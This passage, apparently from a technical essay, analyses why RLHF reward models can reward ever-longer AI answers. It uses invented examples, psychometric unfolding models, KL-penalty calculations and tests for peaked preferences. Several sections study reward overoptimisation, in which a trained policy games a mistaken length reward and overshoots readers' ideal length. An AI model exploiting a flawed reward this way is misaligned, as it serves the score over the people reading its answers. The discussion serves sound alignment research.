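Suppose the invented reader also wants two examples, with a weight of 1/2, while the weight for length is 1/18,000. An answer with 300 words and no examples has a value of −2. An answer with 400 words and two examples has a value of −0.56, so the reader prefers it with a probability of 81%, even though the 300-word answer has exactly the right length. An analyst who recorded only length would take the choice of the longer answer as evidence of an ideal point above 350 words, the midpoint of the two lengths.

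This formula assumes that the best length does not depend on the number of examples. A reader who wants 50 more words for every additional example has a best length of 300 + 50(e − 2), where e is the number of examples. Substituting this for 300 and expanding the square gives a term that multiplies length by the number of examples, so a more general distance also needs weights for pairs of attributes.

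Every added dimension makes the model harder to contradict. When four options are ranked by their distance from a person's ideal point, options on a line can produce seven of the 24 possible rankings. Options in a plane can produce up to 18. In three dimensions they can produce all 24, so no ranking of four options can contradict a model that lets them take any positions.

### Degenerate solutions

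A model can also fit every ranking without showing which answers any reader prefers. Programs that unfold rankings often search for positions whose distances follow the order of each person's preferences, and many do not count equal distances as errors. Such a program can produce a *degenerate solution*, with all the answers at one point and all the readers at another. Every reader is then equally far from every answer, so the measured misfit is zero. In milder forms, a few popular options sit near everyone and the rest are clumped together far away, so the positions reflect average popularity but not the differences between people.

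Measured attributes prevent the options from collapsing together, since word counts fix their positions at 100, 200, 350 and 800 words. A probability model also makes collapse less likely. If all the distances are equal, it predicts 50% for every pair, which fits the data badly when 84% of readers choose the same answer in one pair. The options can still collapse in a model that learns their positions from text embeddings, as some reward models with ideal points do, because it has more freedom to move them.

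Even with fixed positions, θ and s can move together towards the monotone limit when the data show no fall. Unknown positions create a milder ambiguity. Merhof and Meiser point out that reversing the sign of every person's and statement's position leaves all the distances unchanged, so the researcher has to choose which end of the scale counts as high.

### Do people answer questionnaires by proximity?

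Psychologists have argued for decades about whether unfolding (ideal-point) models or dominance models better describe how people answer questionnaires. Merhof and Meiser trace dominance models to Rensis Likert's 1932 work and ideal-point models to Thurstone's 1928 work. Likert's method, which is still the usual one, adds up a person's ratings. It works well if higher ratings always go with more of the trait.

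Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 years After Likert*, argued that Thurstone was right, and that people judging their own attitudes or personality compare themselves with a statement and endorse it if it is close to them. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, the three reached this view after dominance models failed to reproduce personality data well and a more flexible model produced curves that suggested ideal points.

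The two theories differ most for statements in the middle of a scale, such as "My life has had about equal amounts of ups and downs". If people respond by proximity, both very satisfied and very dissatisfied people should reject it. Few questionnaires contain such statements, because developers usually discard statements whose ratings correlate weakly with the total score, and ratings correlate weakly when people at both ends reject a statement. When only extreme statements are left, proponents of both theories agree that the two kinds of model fit about equally well. A questionnaire developed by assuming dominance is therefore a poor test of that assumption.

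Critics such as Spector and Brannick (2010) agreed that an unfolding model can represent such judgements better. In *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales?*, they asked what this implies for factor analysis, which groups statements by the correlations between their ratings.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares were less persuaded by unfolding models. They think people often compare themselves with a threshold, as a dominance model assumes, and they point out that good middle statements are hard to write. For example, people who don't own a daily organizer have no sensible answer to a statement about having one but finding it hard to keep up to date.

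Their most damaging objection is that a second trait can create the appearance of a peak. Agreement with the statement "I enjoy chatting quietly with a friend at a café" might peak at a moderate level of extraversion, or it might rise with both introversion and warmth. The data may not distinguish the two explanations if nothing else in the questionnaire measures warmth. Similarly, annotators who mark down a 900-word AI answer may dislike its repetition, which tends to increase with length, rather than its length.

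In their response, *Improving the Measurement of Psychological Variables*, Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010) granted that Likert's method is good enough for straightforward uses. But they maintained that the response process matters in more complex work, such as computerized tests that choose each question based on earlier answers.

*Examining the Process of Responding to Circumplex Scales of Interpersonal Values Items* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared an unfolding model, the GGUM, with a dominance model of similar complexity, the generalized partial credit model, on responses from 1,893 students. The students rated the importance of 64 statements about goals in dealing with other people, grouped into eight scales of eight, on a five-point scale. Misfit, measured as a chi-square statistic divided by its degrees of freedom, averaged 2.35 for the GGUM and 6.37 for the dominance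 model. For 61 of the 64 statements, the GGUM curve peaked within four standard deviations of the average student.

The count of 61 overstates the support for ideal points. The researchers counted peaks on fitted GGUM curves, which always peak somewhere. For 43 of the 61 statements, the peak lay between two and four standard deviations from the average. If the students' positions follow a normal distribution, only about 2% of them lie beyond two standard deviations on a given side, so few students could have shown a fall in agreement past the peak. The other 18 statements, with peaks within two standard deviations, are better evidence. But the study compared only models with one trait per scale, so it can't rule out the explanation that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares propose.

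The choice of model also made little practical difference overall. GGUM scores predicted other measures of personality and motivation no better than conventional totals did. But the two methods ranked high scorers differently. On the scale for submissive goals, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71 among all students but only 0.03 among the top 100. The two theories also differ most about high scorers, but the study provides no evidence about which ordering is correct.

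### Can an unfolding model fit dominance data?

A good fit from an unfolding model would be convincing evidence that people respond by ideal point only if the model fitted badly when they respond by dominance. Simulations can check this because the researcher knows which model generated the data. In *Assessing Model Fit of the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model*, Alzarouni and De Ayala generated responses from the GGUM and from several dominance models, then fitted both kinds of model to them. They ran each combination of conditions 100 times and compared fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

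The AIC always selected the GGUM when the GGUM had generated the data. When a two-parameter dominance model had generated answers to ten yes-or-no statements, the AIC wrongly selected the GGUM in 64% of runs with 500 respondents and in 99% with 3,000. The error rate was at most 5% with 20 statements and zero with 40. The models were easier to tell apart when ratings had four categories, but with ten statements the AIC still wrongly selected the GGUM in 28–34% of runs. The scales in the student study had only eight statements each.

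A graph shows the cause. In one example, the dominance curve for a yes-or-no statement crosses 50% at the average respondent. A GGUM curve that peaks 2.85 standard deviations above average almost coincides with it from −3 to 3 standard deviations, the range that contains nearly everyone. The GGUM curve falls only beyond that range. The distant ideal point for length has the same effect, and many of the peaks in the student study were in the same place as this one.

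The error rates may be too high. With ten yes-or-no statements and 3,000 respondents, the GGUM's median advantage in AIC was 171 points in the runs where AIC favored it. Chance alone shouldn't give a wrong model that large an advantage over the true one. Alzarouni and De Ayala fitted the two models with different software, which may have calculated the likelihood differently. Ling and colleagues also used different programs for the two models, and their average AIC values of 13,952 for the GGUM and 38,779 for the dominance model are suspiciously far apart for models of similar complexity.

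A 2011 simulation study by Tay and colleagues, summarized by Alzarouni and De Ayala, found that the GGUM fitted dominance data about as well as the two-parameter dominance model on short scales and only slightly worse on long ones. *Can the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model Fit Dominance Responses?* (2025) reports that GGUM curves can overlap the true curves when the responses come from a generalized partial credit model. A good fit for an unfolding model is therefore weak evidence of a peak unless the data include people or options well beyond the peak on both sides.

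### When the data are choices between pairs

Paired comparisons, the usual data for reward models, make the two families even harder to separate. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a 2001 result by Tsai and Böckenholt that choices between two items cannot reveal whether an ideal-point or a dominance model links the items to a trait. The formula for length helps to explain why. Suppose answer i has xᵢ words and also a general quality qᵢ, which all readers value equally. Its value to a reader with ideal point θ is

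qᵢ − (xᵢ − θ)²/s = (qᵢ − xᵢ²/s) + (2xᵢ/s)·θ − θ²/s

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. This leaves each answer with a constant plus a slope multiplied by θ, which is the form of a dominance model. The probability that a reader chooses the longer of two given answers therefore always rises with the reader's ideal point.

Word counts are known, unlike the positions of items in a questionnaire, but quality usually isn't. Suppose all the answers in the invented example are equally good and every reader has an ideal point of 300 words. The readers would make the same choices if their ideal point were 400 words and quality fell by 1.1 points for every extra 100 words. For 200 words against 100, the higher ideal point raises the log-odds from 1.67 to 2.78, and the longer answer's lower quality brings them back to 1.67. To estimate an ideal length from choices, researchers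 therefore have to hold quality constant while varying length, or know how quality changes with length.

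## How a monotone reward comes to reward overshooting

Even when two answers differ only in length, people's choices between them can hide their ideal point. By the formula for paired comparisons, the log-odds of preferring an answer of a words to one of b words are 2(a − b)(θ − m)/s, where m is the pair midpoint. The invented reader has θ = 300 and s = 18,000. Suppose annotators with this reader's taste compare only pairs centred on 150 words, such as 100 words against 200, or 50 against 250. Then

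log-odds(a over b) = 2(a − b)(300 − 150)/18,000 = (a − b)/60

For training pairs centred on 150 words, the Bradley–Terry model makes exactly the same predictions from the straight line r(x) = x/60, which never stops rising, as from the true curve. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training, but that test can't distinguish the line from the curve if the held-out pairs are also centred on 150 words. The two scores give the same probability for each such pair, so they have the same loss however many pairs the developers collect.

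When the pairs are centred on 300 words, the log-odds are always zero, so length appears not to matter. When the pairs are centred on 450 words, the log-odds are −(a − b)/60, so the best-fitting score is −x/60, which ranks the shortest answer highest. The reader's taste is the same in all three cases.

Real pairs have a range of midpoints. Suppose the developers sample both answers from a starting policy whose lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 150 words and a standard deviation of 60. (The few negative lengths this implies hardly affect the results.) The midpoints then have a standard deviation of about 42 words, and only about one pair in 5,000 has a midpoint above 300. Most of those midpoints are barely above 300, where the reader has almost no preference for the shorter answer. The preference for the longer answer also weakens as the midpoint rises, which is a subtler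 sign of the peak, but a value that flattens without ever falling, such as ln(x), would produce the same sign.

### Optimising the straight line

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses this formula to calculate how true reward changes as a policy optimises a mistaken one. The same calculation works for the invented example if the reward depends only on length.

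The starting density of length x is proportional to exp(−(x − 150)²/7,200), since 2 × 60² = 7,200. With the straight-line reward, the new density is proportional to

exp(−(x − 150)²/7,200 + x/(60β))

The squared term hasn't changed, so the new lengths also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 words. The mean is where the slope of the exponent is zero:

−(x − 150)/3,600 + 1/(60β) = 0, so x = 150 + 60/β

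Halving β doubles the distance the policy moves, and nothing in the formula makes it stop at 300 words.

The true reward, −(x − 300)²/18,000, adds a second squared term to the exponent. The new mean is

(150 + 300k)/(1 + k), where k = 0.4/β

This is a weighted average of the starting mean and the ideal point, so it can't exceed 300. The variance shrinks from 3,600 to 3,600/(1 + k).

Under either reward, the expected true value is

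−[(mean − 300)² + variance]/18,000

The variance matters because a policy with the right average length can still write many answers that are too short or too long. At the start, the expected value is −(22,500 + 3,600)/18,000 = −1.45.

| β (invented example) | Mean length, straight-line reward | Straight-line reward earned | True value | Mean length, true peaked reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
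| Before training | 150 words | 2.5 | −1.45 | 150 words | −1.45 |
| 0.4 | 300 words | 5.0 | −0.20 | 225 words | −0.41 |
| 0.2 | 450 words | 7.5 | −1.45 | 250 words | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | 750 words | 12.5 | −11.45 | 270 words | −0.09 |

At β = 0.4, training on the mistaken reward produces better answers than training on the true one. The true reward flattens near its peak, so the KL penalty holds the policy trained on it back at 225 words, while the mistaken reward rises by the same amount with every added word. Developers who tested the policy trained on the mistaken reward at this stage would see a real improvement. At β = 0.2, that improvement has disappeared, although the mistaken reward has tripled since the start. At β = 0.1, the answers are far worse than before training.

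The KL penalty slows the overshoot but contains no information about where to stop. The straight-line reward brings the mean to 300 words only if β is 60/(300 − 150) = 0.4, and developers would need to know the ideal point to calculate that value.

The early improvement may help to explain why, in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and Goyal, 2023), a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the gains of RLHF over supervised fine-tuning. If a policy's answers start out too short, rewarding length alone makes them better for a while. Another possibility is that the evaluation favoured long answers.

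The rise and fall also has a simple form. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Under the straight-line reward, the mean length is 150 + 60√2·d, and the expected true value is

−1.45 + √2·d − 0.4·d²

This peaks at d ≈ 1.77 when β is 0.4. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar hump when they used DPO and two related methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts. As the policies moved further from their starting point, GPT-4 preferred their summaries to human-written ones more often at first, then less often. A quadratic in d fitted these win rates about as well as the more elaborate curve the researchers adopted from earlier work. The resemblance doesn't show that length caused the fall, since many other flaws in a reward could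 produce a hump.

Best-of-n selection overshoots much less in this example because it can only choose among answers the starting policy already writes. Choosing the longest of 64 answers gives an average of about 290 words, and choosing the longest of 1,000 gives about 345.

A monotone reward can also shorten answers that are already too short. Suppose the developers train the reward model on answers from a more long-winded model, with pairs centred on 450 words. The score −x/60 then moves the policy's mean length from 150 words to 150 − 60/β, which is 90 words at β = 1 and 30 words at β = 0.5.

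### Scores beyond the last comparison

Even with a flexible network, the data don't determine the scores of answers longer than any that annotators judged. Rafailov and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO. In their simplest example, annotators compare two responses twice and prefer each once, and a third response never appears in the data. A policy that gives each of the compared responses half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that always gives the third.

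Comparing an option only once can be worse than not comparing it at all. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the best of three options has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. Annotators compare the best option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, the best-fitting scores put it infinitely far ahead. A reward network is less prone to this error because it doesn't learn a separate score for each response, but a few unusual choices about very long answers could still distort its scores.

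It is harder to tell whether preference datasets lack answers beyond the peak. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common datasets. This would happen if most pair midpoints were below the ideal length, but also if preference kept rising with length. By contrast, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no bias towards longer answers in its own human ratings and rankings. Some studies limit answer length by design. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI judgements in many languages, capped answers at 300 words, so its data can't show what people think of a 900-word answer.

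A network's architecture partly determines how it behaves beyond its training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction from the origin outside the training data. In their experiments, the predictions straightened almost immediately outside that data, and the networks failed to continue a quadratic curve.

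Suppose a reward model in the invented example learns the true curve perfectly up to 250 words and then continues in a straight line. At 250 words the curve is rising by 1/180 of a point per word, so the score keeps rising at that rate for longer responses. The policy's most likely length is then 350 words at β = 0.1 and 550 words at β = 0.05. The policy overshoots even though the model's scores are correct for every length in its data.

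This result may not carry over to the transformers developers use as reward models. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained with squared error, not the Bradley–Terry loss. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, note that the result doesn't automatically extend to smooth activation functions such as GELU, although the GELU network they tested also diverged from its target on both sides of the data. A transformer also reads a sequence of tokens and doesn't take length as an input. Most transformers normalise the internal state before the last layer, which limits how high the score can go. But for training to overshoot, the score only has to keep rising over the lengths the policy can reach.

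By contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. They tested eight datasets, including Amazon reviews with a small transformer. The constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. If reward models behave this way, the score for very long answers would level off and might fall. But the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so every constant is an equally good prediction, and the theory doesn't predict whether the score would settle above or below that of a 300-word answer. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, so its outputs may resemble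 adversarial inputs more than ordinary unfamiliar text.

Rafailov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They measured how well a linear function of length predicted the reward implicit in a DPO policy. The fit was much better for a 1-billion-parameter model than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and better when the policy had stayed close to its starting point. They hypothesize that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. If they are right, larger reward models should be less prone to treating reward as a linear function of length.

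*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows that a reward able to represent a peak may not learn one. The reward came from a classifier that distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's, using eight features, including length, together with their squares and products. A negative coefficient on squared length could have produced an ideal length, but the coefficients on length and squared length were both positive for both adult and child audiences. These two terms therefore increased at a growing rate as answers got longer.

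The researchers then froze the reward and trained the policy on it. The policy's average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while GPT-5.1's answers averaged 532. By the end, a GPT-5.1 answer outscored a policy answer only about 8% of the time, although the classifier was meant to score GPT-5.1's answers higher. The learned reward clearly drove length far past its target. But the classifier learned which model wrote each answer, not which answer people preferred, so the target was GPT-5.1's typical length rather than a human ideal point.

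### When the labels leave out the cost of reading

A reward model may also predict its annotators' preferences correctly while the annotators misjudge what readers want. OpenAI says ChatGPT was often too verbose partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* likewise attributes the bias toward longer answers in preference data to annotators who like detail. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source tests whether annotators take length as a sign of effort.

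Careful comparison takes time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to estimate how strongly annotators prefer an answer, suggests that annotators may skim or skip parts of longer texts. Haste may make them favour longer answers, but this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving annotators different amounts of time for the same pairs and checking whether those with less time choose the longer answer more often.

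Haste could have two quite different effects. Suppose a hurried annotator in the invented example reads both answers but adds a bonus of e points per word for apparent effort. The apparent value is

−(x − 300)²/18,000 + e·x

which peaks at 300 + 9,000e words. With a bonus of one point per 90 words, the peak moves to 400 words. A reward model could learn this curve perfectly and training would stop near 400, which is too long but not disastrous.

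An annotator who skims may instead feel none of the burden of reading. The second term in the invented curve 10·ln(x) − x/30 represents that burden. Without it, the curve is 10·ln(x), which never stops rising. The reward model would then learn a monotone reward from annotators who sincerely preferred the longer answer every time, and adding longer answers to the data wouldn't reveal a peak.

A scoring rule can leave out the same drawback. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that learned to name the emotions people express. Its reward counted matches with a reference list and ignored synonyms, so extra words could earn a match but carried no penalty. The model began producing long lists of emotion words that were harder to read, and the researchers had to add a length penalty.

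AI judges that grade against a rubric might create a similar incentive. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges graded medical answers. On one dataset, among answers to the same question graded by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with an increase of 0.59 in rubric score and a rank 1.31 places better. On another dataset, of medical conversations, the increase in rubric score ranged from 0.68 to 1.23. Longer answers may have deserved higher scores because they covered more of what a patient needed. The figures also can't show whether scores stop rising at some length, because a single effect per doubling assumes that they keep rising.

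### A peak in the wrong place

A reward with a peak can still be wrong if it combines questions that need different lengths. Suppose half the questions in another invented example have an ideal length of 100 words and half have an ideal of 500, with s = 18,000 for both. The average value of an x-word answer is

−[(x − 100)² + (x − 500)²]/36,000 = −[(x − 300)² + 40,000]/18,000

The average peaks at 300 words, which is the wrong length for every question. Pairwise choices also favor 300 words. A 300-word answer beats a 100-word one only 10% of the time on the short questions but almost always on the long ones, so it wins 55% of the time overall. By symmetry, it also beats a 500-word answer 55% of the time.

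With this error, the policy settles at 300 words as β shrinks and loses 2.2 points on each question compared with the ideal answer, whereas with a monotone reward the loss keeps growing. Stopping early could prevent the overshoot under the straight-line reward, because that policy passed through 300 words as its answers got longer. It can't fix this error, because no single length is right for both kinds of question.

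The two errors can overlap, though. If the policy moves from 150 words to 300, answers to the long questions improve and answers to the short ones get worse. The average loss falls from about 3.5 points to 2.2, ignoring the spread of lengths. But answers to the short questions were already 50 words too long, so even though the reward has a peak, training made them overshoot the ideal point further while the reward rose.

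A reward model receives the prompt, so it can in principle learn a different ideal length for each question. This is easy when the user asks for a detailed answer, a case mentioned in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). Differences between readers are harder to learn, because two people can send the same prompt and want different lengths. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), chosen and rejected answers had similar average lengths across a set of simulated people, even though the simulated AI professors clearly favoured longer answers. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, however.

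Telling the model about the reader doesn't solve the problem either. In *Remembered as Brief*, models that applied a stated preference for short answers to every question left out more of the critical items. Fitting a separate reward for each group of readers doesn't remove the monotone reward. Wiliński and colleagues did this for adults and children, and both rewards rose with length.

### What fresh comparisons repair

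The obvious remedy for overshooting is to have annotators compare the policy's new answers. Suppose the developers in the original invented example train at β = 0.2, so the policy's answers average 450 words. The new pairs are then centred on about 450 words, and when two answers differ by 100 words, the reader prefers the shorter one 84% of the time. These pairs capture the fall in preference for longer answers that the earlier pairs missed. Whether the reward model learns the peak depends on how the developers use the new data.

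If they discard the old comparisons and fit another straight line, the score becomes −x/60. Continuing training from the current policy at the same β moves the mean length from 450 words back to 150. The next round of pairs is centred on 150 words again, so the policy returns to 450. It can alternate between these two lengths indefinitely.

If the developers combine equal numbers of old and new pairs but still fit a straight line, the two slopes cancel and length appears not to matter. If they also add a squared term to the score, its slope must be 1/60 at 150 words and −1/60 at 450. The slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero halfway between, at 300 words. This recovers the ideal point exactly, but only because the developers kept the old data and allowed the score to curve.

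Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of this kind, though they measured overall reward, not length. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model chose between the answers in place of human annotators. The researchers retrained a small reward model on these choices and optimised the policy again. Over four rounds, the small model's scores came closer to those of the larger one. When they optimised the policy strongly, its true reward collapsed after one round but stayed positive after four. The gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

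Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest, as in the invented example. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. A policy that had badly overoptimised its reward often failed to recover when training continued from it, even after fresh comparisons had improved the reward model.

Wiliński and colleagues tested a case where length itself was the problem. They kept refitting their classifier on a mixture of the original data and the policy's recent answers. Average length stayed near 648 tokens, compared with 1,480 when the classifier was frozen, though it was still 22% above the GPT-5.1 average. With refitting, an AI judge preferred the policy's answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the frozen reward. But a frozen reward that left out length reached 83.7%, so most of the benefit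 came from removing the incentive to write more, not from finding the right length.

New comparisons can't correct errors in the annotators' own judgements. If a hurried annotator appears to prefer responses of 400 words, new comparisons will show the same preference, and so will any evaluation by the same people. Wolf and colleagues couldn't detect this kind of error, because they treated the larger reward model's scores as the truth. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators form their preferences on the spot from cues in the task, and that the resulting inconsistency is biased in particular directions. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Their evidence is about harm, not length, but if judgements of length have a similar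 bias, collecting more of them will make the wrong ideal point look more certain.

When ideal points differ between questions, a failed policy can also look successful. Suppose the policy writes answers of about 300 words when half the questions need 100 and half need 500. In a choice between 250 and 350 words, readers prefer the longer answer 10% of the time on the short questions and 90% on the long ones. Overall, they prefer it 50% of the time, as they would if 300 words were right for every question. To see the difference, developers have to analyse the two kinds of question separately, with enough comparisons of each. At seven minutes per comparison, annotators need almost 120 hours to make 1,000.

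## Testing for a peak in human judgements of AI answers

A researcher who claims that liking for an attribute peaks must show that liking rises at low amounts and falls at high ones. A correlation between length and ratings can't show both, because it reduces the relationship to one slope. That slope depends on which lengths people rated as well as on their taste.

Suppose the invented reader with the value curve 10·ln(x) − x/30 rates many answers whose lengths are spread evenly from almost zero to some maximum. The best-fitting straight line through the ratings rises if the maximum is 500 words, is flat if it is 900 words and falls if it is 2,000 words.

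The usual next step is to fit a quadratic, rating = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x², and to claim a peak if b₂ is negative and statistically significant. But a negative b₂ shows only that the curve bends downwards, as does a curve that keeps rising but ever more slowly. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, a post on a research methods blog, says that quadratic regressions therefore can't diagnose a U shape, upright or inverted. According to his journal article, *Two Lines* (2018), they give the wrong answer 100% of the time in some scenarios, for example by finding a turning point in log(x), which has none.

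The hypothetical annotator who skims, and so values an answer of x words at 10·ln(x), shows how this happens. If answer lengths are spread evenly from almost zero to 900 words, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at 720. With lengths spread this way, the peak is always at 80% of the maximum, so raising the maximum to 2,000 words moves the supposed ideal point to 1,600. Collecting more ratings only makes the squared term more statistically significant. Simonsohn has since raised the same objection to a paper that fitted a quadratic to the relationship between AI involvement and creativity.

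### Testing the slope on both sides

*With or Without U* (Lind and Mehlum, 2010) derives a stricter test. The researcher chooses an interval, such as 100 to 900 words, and calculates the slope of the fitted curve at each end. For a quadratic, the slope at x is b₁ + 2b₂x. An inverted U requires a positive slope at the lower end and a negative slope at the upper end. The manual for Lind's software on R-universe describes a joint test of these two conditions. The joint result is only as significant as the weaker of the two individual results.

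Suppose a study finds a slope of +2.2 points per 100 words at 100 words and −0.5 at 900, each with a standard error of 0.4. The fitted curve peaks at about 750 words, and the squared term is highly significant. But the slope at 900 words is only 1.25 standard errors below zero (one-sided p = 0.11), so Lind and Mehlum's test would not establish a peak.

This test still depends on fitting the right kind of curve. For the skimming annotator, the quadratic falls by 2.2 points per 100 words at 900 words, so with enough ratings the test would detect a peak that doesn't exist. Lind and Mehlum derived the test for a large class of models, so it also works with a curve built from ln(x) and x, which would give the right answer here, but researchers rarely know the right curve in advance.

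Simonsohn's alternative avoids choosing a curve. In an early version on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn fits a quadratic, finds its peak, and then fits one straight line to the data below that point and another to the data above it. A significant rise in the first line and a significant fall in the second are evidence of a peak. The table applies the two tests to the invented reader and the skimming annotator, with lengths from almost zero to 900 words and enough ratings that chance doesn't affect the results.

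| Slopes in points per 100 words (invented example) | Reader with an ideal of 300 words | Annotator who skims |
|---|---|---|
| True peak | 300 words | None |
| Peak of fitted quadratic | 450 words | 720 words |
| Quadratic's slope at the two ends | +5.6 and −5.6 | +8.9 and −2.2 |
| Slope of the lower line | +3.3 | +4.2 |
| Slope of the upper line | −1.8 | +1.2 |

Only fitting two lines distinguishes these people. But the break between the lines isn't an estimate of the ideal point, which for the reader is 150 words lower. Critics also point out that the two lines needn't meet at the break, though value presumably changes smoothly there. Choosing the break and testing the slopes on the same data may make a fall due to chance look real, so a cautious researcher could use half the data to choose the break and the other half to test the slopes.

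Both tests can be adapted to choices between two answers, because with a quadratic value curve the preference for the longer answer depends on the slope at the midpoint of the two lengths. The simplest version sorts the pairs by midpoint. If there is a peak and the answers are otherwise equally good, the longer one should win more than half the time in pairs with low midpoints and less than half the time in those with high midpoints. The test covers only the range of the midpoints. If every 900-word answer competes with a 100-word one, no midpoint is above 500 words, and any peak beyond that is an extrapolation.

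Researchers also need fewer choices to detect the fall if they compare lengths well past the suspected peak. The invented reader with the quadratic value curve prefers 300 words to 400 in only 64% of choices, so a researcher needs about 100 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The same reader prefers 400 words to 500 in 84% of choices, and about 15 choices give the same chance of detection. Real studies need more, because choices by the same person or about the same question tend to be similar.

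### Asking whether the amount is right

Sensory researchers, who study how people perceive food and other products, often ask about the ideal amount directly. On a *just-about-right scale*, which usually has five points, a taster says whether a soup has too little salt, about the right amount, or too much. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* uses a five-point scale of the same form for verbosity.

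Readers' judgements of length are more useful when they also rate how much they like the answer overall. Suppose 100 people read a 500-word answer to the question in the invented example. Fifty say the length is about right and give the answer an average of 7.5 out of 9. Forty say it is too long and give it 6.0, and ten say it is too short and give it 7.0. Judging the answer too long therefore goes with a penalty of 1.5 points, and judging it too short with a penalty of 0.5. Multiplying each penalty by the share of readers who made that complaint gives 0.6 and 0.05 points, so this answer should be shortened.

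If people rate the same answer at several lengths, the length that equal numbers call too short and too long estimates their median ideal point. The scale also shows differences between readers that their choices between answers can hide. If half the readers want 100 words and half want 500, they will split evenly between calling a 300-word answer too short and too long, whereas readers who all want 300 will call it about right.

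The scale assumes that a right amount exists, and it may prompt complaints that people wouldn't otherwise make. People may also ask for more of anything that sounds good, so they might say an answer isn't detailed enough without liking a more detailed one any better. To check, researchers can show them the more detailed version and see whether they like it more.

### Rewriting one answer at several lengths

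Answers that differ in length usually differ in content too. A researcher can control for this by rewriting one answer at, for example, 150, 300, 450, 600 and 900 words, and checking that every version makes the same points. Each reader then compares several pairs of versions in random order, so the researcher can fit a curve for each person and avoid mistaking a mixture of opposite tastes for a shared peak.

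If the versions all contain the same information, however, they differ only in the effort they take to read, and liking should fall steadily from the shortest version that is still easy to follow. Such an experiment could show that people dislike padding without showing how long they want answers to be.

The test also needs a second series of versions, in which the writer adds new information in order of importance. Padding the 300-word answer to 600 words lowers the invented reader's score by 10 points. Reaching 600 words with new information lowers it by only 3.1, because the information adds 6.9. The first series isolates the burden of reading, and the second shows where the benefit of more information stops outweighing that burden.

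### How much a peak matters

A peak can be statistically clear and still make little difference. Two measures would help show how badly the assumption of monotonicity fails. The first is the share of comparisons in which the fitted curve predicts that people prefer the shorter answer. For a quadratic, these are the pairs whose midpoint is above the ideal point. The second is the average value people would lose if they always received the longer answer in a pair instead of the better one.

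The table calculates both for the invented reader, using the quadratic with an ideal point of 300 words.

| Lengths compared (invented example) | Pairs beyond the peak | Average value lost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 350 and 400 words | 1 of 6 | 0.07 points |
| 100, 200, 350 and 800 words | 3 of 6 | 6.5 points |

Replacing a single 400-word answer with an 800-word one multiplies the loss by more than 90, even though the reader's taste hasn't changed. Both measures are hard to interpret without knowing the range of answer lengths used to compute them.

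For training, the range that matters is the one the policy can reach. In the earlier invented example of training on a straight-line reward, only about one starting pair in 5,000 was beyond the peak, yet at β = 0.1 the trained policy's answers were worth 11.4 points less than those of a policy trained on the true reward. Developers should also calculate the loss at the lengths the trained policy produces, and collect human judgements there.

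### What people choose when length varies

The best recent experiment on length is in *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level told the model how deep, precise, complete and nuanced to be. Fifty-one lawyers then made 1,530 choices between answers from different levels and preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons.

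To separate the two, the researchers reversed which answer was longer. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one by as much as the old one had been shorter. If the old answer had 700 words and the excellent one had 1,000, the new one would have about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs.

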